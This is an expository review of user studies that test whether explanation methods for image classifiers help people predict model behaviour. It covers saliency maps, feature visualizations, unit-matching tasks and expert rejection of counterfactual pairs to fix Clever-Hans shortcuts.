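The answer key counts the shape of the animal's blocks as relevant and its posture as irrelevant, because only shape moves the classifier's score in a fairly consistent direction. But bending the animal reversed the classifier's answer almost as often as changing the shape of its blocks did, and moved the score slightly more (a median of 0.61 compared with 0.58). Defining relevance by consistency is sensible for someone who wants a rule for predicting the classifier's answers, but participants who correctly thought that posture sometimes affects the answer lost the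 point.

As the counting model would predict, many participants also rejected colour because they expected every picture to fit the rule. A single blue Stretchy was enough for them to decide that colour didn't matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour clue in every group. Others wrote that Peekies were only more likely to be blue, which helped them cope with the exceptions.

The concept group's 32.2% is well below chance, so the highlighting misled people. Participants in this group called the background relevant 81% of the time and colour only 32% of the time. An animal's colour and the shape of its blocks occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region cannot distinguish between them. Participants also expected a relevant part to be highlighted completely and consistently, and one complained that at least the entire animal was highlighted in every picture.

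Because the answer is known, responses can be marked strictly, but this study made the task easier by giving participants a list of five attributes, so they never had to discover or name one. They also did not have to say which colour went with which answer. They made no trial-by-trial guesses, so there is no learning curve. The Two4Two program could easily supply pairs that differ in one attribute for such guesses, and the classifier's scores would provide the feedback.

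### Predicting a classifier that relies on snow

Colin and colleagues tested saliency maps on real photographs, using a husky-or-wolf classifier known to rely on the background. People who had studied only photographs and the classifier's predictions correctly predicted its output on new photographs 55.7% of the time after five training images and 62.9% after fifteen. People who also saw maps from Grad-CAM, the most useful of the six saliency methods, were correct 77.6% and 84.1% of the time. Two other methods also helped significantly, one that covers parts of the picture in turn and one that averages the gradient over many noisy copies.

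Finding the snow without a map was evidently hard, even though it filled much of the picture. Fifteen photographs sorted by the model's answer resemble a small version of the Two4Two grid, but here participants did badly with the photographs alone and well with the highlighting. The feature probably explains the difference. Snow occupies its own region, so a map can separate it from the animal. People also ignore snow when asked about dogs, whereas the Two4Two participants had a list of things to consider that included the background.

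In Colin and colleagues' two harder tests, nobody had established which features the models relied on. For the leaf test, Colin and colleagues chose two plant families that people can't separate by the outline of the leaf, so that participants would need finer clues such as the veins or the edge. Three maps helped significantly, including the plain gradient map, which had been among the least useful for huskies and wolves. For the foxes, people without a map were right about 60% of the time in every round, and no map changed this significantly. Without a known feature to check against, it is impossible to tell whether the fox maps marked the wrong places or marked the right places without helping people, although Colin and colleagues' measure of similarity supports the second.

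They also tried to predict which maps would help from a standard automatic score called faithfulness, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the pixels a map marks as most important are removed. Maps that scored well didn't help people more, and some of the best-scoring ones helped least. They tested visual complexity too, measured by the size of the map's compressed file. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but complexity didn't explain the failure with foxes. A map can describe the model accurately without teaching people anything, so these scores can't replace tests with human participants.

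### Choosing the image that excites a unit

Another kind of test with a known answer uses a small part of the model. The inner layers of an image network contain thousands of units, and each unit produces a number, its activation, for every picture. Researchers can compute this number for any picture, so they know which of two pictures activates a given unit more, even though they don't know in words what the unit responds to. The known answer is therefore similar to a model's prediction, but it comes from a unit that might be much simpler than a whole classifier.

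Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues turned this into a forced choice in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). One side of the screen shows a participant nine images that strongly excite the unit, and the other side shows nine that excite it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant must pick the one that excites the unit. The participant then sees the correct answer, and the next trial uses a different unit.

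The reference images were either photographs or synthetic pictures called feature visualizations, which many researchers use to study what units do. To make one, researchers start from noise and follow the gradient of the unit's activation until it is very highly activated, adding constraints to keep the result from looking like static.

Ten people who knew about image networks chose correctly 92% (±2) of the time with photographs as references and 82% (±4) with synthetic pictures. They were also almost four seconds faster with photographs. This is surprising because the synthetic pictures excite the units about ten times as strongly and are supposed to contain only what matters to the unit. Without references, people were close to chance, so they couldn't reliably find the answer from the new photographs alone.

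A second experiment with 23 people compared ways of presenting the references. With a single strongly exciting image, people were right 73% of the time when it was a photograph and 64% when it was synthetic. With nine images of each kind, the figures were 91% and 72%. Adding more images and including the least exciting ones both tended to help, which supports showing people contrasting examples. Three participants in the first experiment emphasized that the least exciting images were important to their decisions. A few others said the choice was trivial if they could recognize which new photograph belonged with those images, so a person can score well by learning what a unit doesn't respond to.

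Experts did no better than lay participants. Units that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret were at most slightly easier than randomly chosen ones. Borowski and colleagues looked into why some units were hard, and found reference images that varied widely or seemed to share nothing that people have a concept for. They were also often surprised when participants chose correctly, and couldn't see how the participants had done it. For those units, people could predict the model's behavior even though no one had a name for the feature.

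The poor results for synthetic pictures don't apply directly to morphed faces, because a feature visualization starts from noise, has no generator to keep it realistic, and gives the participant no original to compare it with. But they suggest that any experiment with generated pairs should include a group that sees ordinary photographs sorted by the model's score. The Two4Two study had such a group, and participants did nearly as well with the sorted pictures as with the edited ones.

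In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) set people a stricter task than matching pictures to a set of examples. They had to predict how covering part of a picture, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 60% of the time with no references and 68% with synthetic pictures, and simpler kinds of reference image helped about as much. This is a small gain compared with the matching task, where the same kind of synthetic picture had raised accuracy from near chance to 82%. Much of that earlier success may have come from recognizing the general type of picture a unit prefers, without knowing which part of the picture activates it.

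### Larger models and less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the matching task on nine networks to see whether larger or better-trained ones have units that are easier to understand. The smallest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters and the largest has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each network, at least 63 MTurk workers judged 84 randomly chosen units, with 30 people judging each unit.

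With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and neither larger networks nor more training data helped. People did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by then. Units were no easier to interpret in more accurate classifiers, or in classifiers whose mistakes resembled people's.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that photographs were better references than synthetic pictures for every network on which they compared the two. Synthetic pictures worked much better for a robustly trained network than for its ordinary version, but photographs still helped far more for both. The difference between the two versions fits Talbot and colleagues' finding that edits from a non-robust network had almost no effect.

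The 80% accuracy depends heavily on using extreme images. In the main experiment, the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in a collection of over a million. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with slightly less extreme photographs, beginning at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic pictures as references. Units that were easy with extreme images were not reliably easy with less extreme ones.

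One possible explanation is that a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones, which would make the harder test unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one smooth peak. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two kinds of picture can produce overlapping activations.

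This result matters for any experiment with contrastive pairs because researchers usually choose pairs with a large difference to give participants a clear signal. People who reached 67% on the morphed mugshots, where the predictions differed by 28 points, might do much worse on faces whose predictions differ by five. Testing them on a range of gaps would show how quickly their accuracy falls as the gap shrinks.

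### Whether practice helps

None of these experiments measured a learning curve for a unit. Participants received feedback after every trial, but the next trial was about a different unit, so the feedback could only improve their general approach. Lay participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said the feedback helped them learn new strategies, and most participants reported changing their approach during the experiment.

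The only direct measurement in that study comes from a consistency check at the end of the first experiment, when participants repeated six trials from each condition. Accuracy rose most in the condition without references, rose a little with photographs and fell slightly with synthetic images. Many participants remembered the repeated trials, so the gain without references probably came from remembering the answers.

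Zimmermann and colleagues tried to keep practice from affecting their data by allowing each worker to take part only once. They excluded 10,570 responses only because they came from people who had already participated. The released dataset includes these responses, so someone could compare the workers' first and later sessions to see whether experience helps. A better experiment would give each person 40 pairs for the same unit, with the reference images removed. That would test whether people can learn what a unit responds to from feedback alone, as the mugshot participants had to do for the detention model.

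### Replacing the participants

Testing units on people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data, with more than 130,000 responses, so that others could develop a program to estimate how well people would do on a unit. If such a program were accurate, researchers could even use it to train networks to have legible units.

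They tested two simple properties that might make a unit easier to understand: responding to one small spot in a picture instead of a wide area, and responding to few pictures. Neither was reliably related to people's accuracy.

Noise in the human scores also limits how closely even a perfect predictor could match them. With 30 answers per unit and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error for a unit is about 7 points, so two units that people find equally easy will often have scores 10 points apart.

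*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures that don't imitate participants. The method converts the example images for a unit into numerical descriptions of their meaning, then computes how clear their common theme is and whether they contain several distinct themes. User studies compared these measures with human judgments. A clear theme should make the matching task easier, but the theme could belong to something that merely accompanies what the unit responds to, such as the grass under a cow.

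Newer work uses AI models instead of human participants. In a pilot for *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at sets of four generated images for each of 100 randomly chosen features of a network. They didn't know which of three methods had produced each set. Each rater described what the images had in common and rated how clear the common element was on a scale of 1 to 4. The people and both AI models gave the highest scores to the same method.

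This agreement is weak evidence about whether an AI model could replace participants in a test with a known answer, because the pilot had no right answers. Nobody had to predict which new picture would activate the feature, so a method could score well by producing clear pictures of the wrong thing. The researchers also measured how similar the raters' descriptions were, but raters can give similar descriptions without identifying the right feature. Hase and Bansal had already found that ratings of explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations worked.

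The matching task would be a better test for AI raters, since the unit's activation provides the answer for any picture and nobody has to collect human labels. But a high score wouldn't be enough to show that an AI rater can substitute for people, because it might recognize a texture that people can't see. It would also have to fail on the same units as people do, and checking this requires human data such as Zimmermann and colleagues'.

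### Rejecting a wrong feature

In all these tests people tried to work out what a model uses. Someone who knows the subject can do something easier with a pair, which is to say whether the model ought to be using what changed. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, built a procedure on this. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements.)

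Their example comes from drug and chemical safety testing, where specialists count follicles, the structures that contain egg cells, in slices of rat ovary. A primordial follicle has a single layer of granulosa cells, and a growing follicle has more. A model had learned to tell them apart with high accuracy, but its saliency maps didn't highlight the cell layers or clearly show what it was using instead. When Bender and colleagues made counterfactual images, the follicles changed in size.

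Growing follicles are usually larger than primordial ones, so a model may learn to use size as a shortcut. In a later set of 1,507 follicles, 776 were small and primordial and 459 were big and growing. A model that used only size would classify 82% of the set correctly, but it would misclassify every big primordial follicle and every small growing one.

The comparison with saliency maps is not quite fair, though, because the maps explained a different model from the one the counterfactual pairs explained. To make the counterfactual images, Bender and colleagues masked the surroundings of each follicle and trained a new classifier on the masked images, whereas the maps explained the original classifier. Both classifiers learned from similar data, so both may well have relied on size, but the pairs don't prove that the original did.

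The procedure for correcting a model works like this:

1. Take a training image and change it until the model's answer changes.
2. Show the original and the changed image side by side to an expert, who decides whether the feature that truly defines the class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the changed image to the training data with its original label. An enlarged primordial follicle, for instance, goes in as "primordial".
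4. Retrain the model on the larger set and repeat.

Each rejected pair weakens the link between the shortcut and the label. The share of pairs that the expert accepts also measures progress. Ordinary test accuracy can't do this if the test images contain the same shortcut, because a model that relies on size will do well on them.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tests the procedure on five sets of images, some with planted shortcuts. In one, a copyright tag in the corner of a portrait was more visible when the person was smiling. In another, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the much larger background was correlated with it. The paper reports the average of four accuracies, measured separately for images with and without the shortcut in each class,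 so a model that used only the shortcut would score about 50%. The procedure raised this average from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares, from 51.3% to 79.6% on the portraits, and from 65.9% to 83.9% on a third set, of follicle images.

The "expert" behind these gains was another neural network, trained on images without the shortcut, so the gains don't measure what people can do. A human took this role only on the squares, with a weaker shortcut and a single round of correction. The human's verdicts improved the classifier, though less than the network's did. Random verdicts reduced the classifier to guessing, so the improvement came from the judgments and not just from the extra images.

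People can easily tell whether a square or its background has changed, so this task doesn't test them very hard. Images of follicles would be a much better test, because an expert would have to notice whether a layer of cells had appeared in an image that had also changed in other ways. Comparing the expert's answers with the network's outputs on the same pairs could then show how often the expert was right.

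The choice between accepting and rejecting a pair also doesn't cover the common case where the defining feature changes together with another feature the model uses. For example, if a model uses both cell layers and size, the edited follicle may gain a layer and grow larger. The expert accepts the pair because the defining feature has changed, and the model's reliance on size remains. An expert may also reject a pair because of a side effect that the model doesn't use, as some Two4Two participants did when they noticed the background. Letting people mark each visible change separately would help with the mixed pairs, but identifying the side effects would require running the model on each change alone.

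The method that makes the pairs also affects what an expert can reject. When Bender and colleagues tried three older image editors in place of their own, two produced no improvement on the squares and the third raised the average to 88.1%. One of the two that failed on the squares reached 79.4% on the portraits, almost as good as the new editor. Bender and colleagues explain that older editors can favour changes that affect few pixels, and a copyright tag covers far fewer pixels than a background does.
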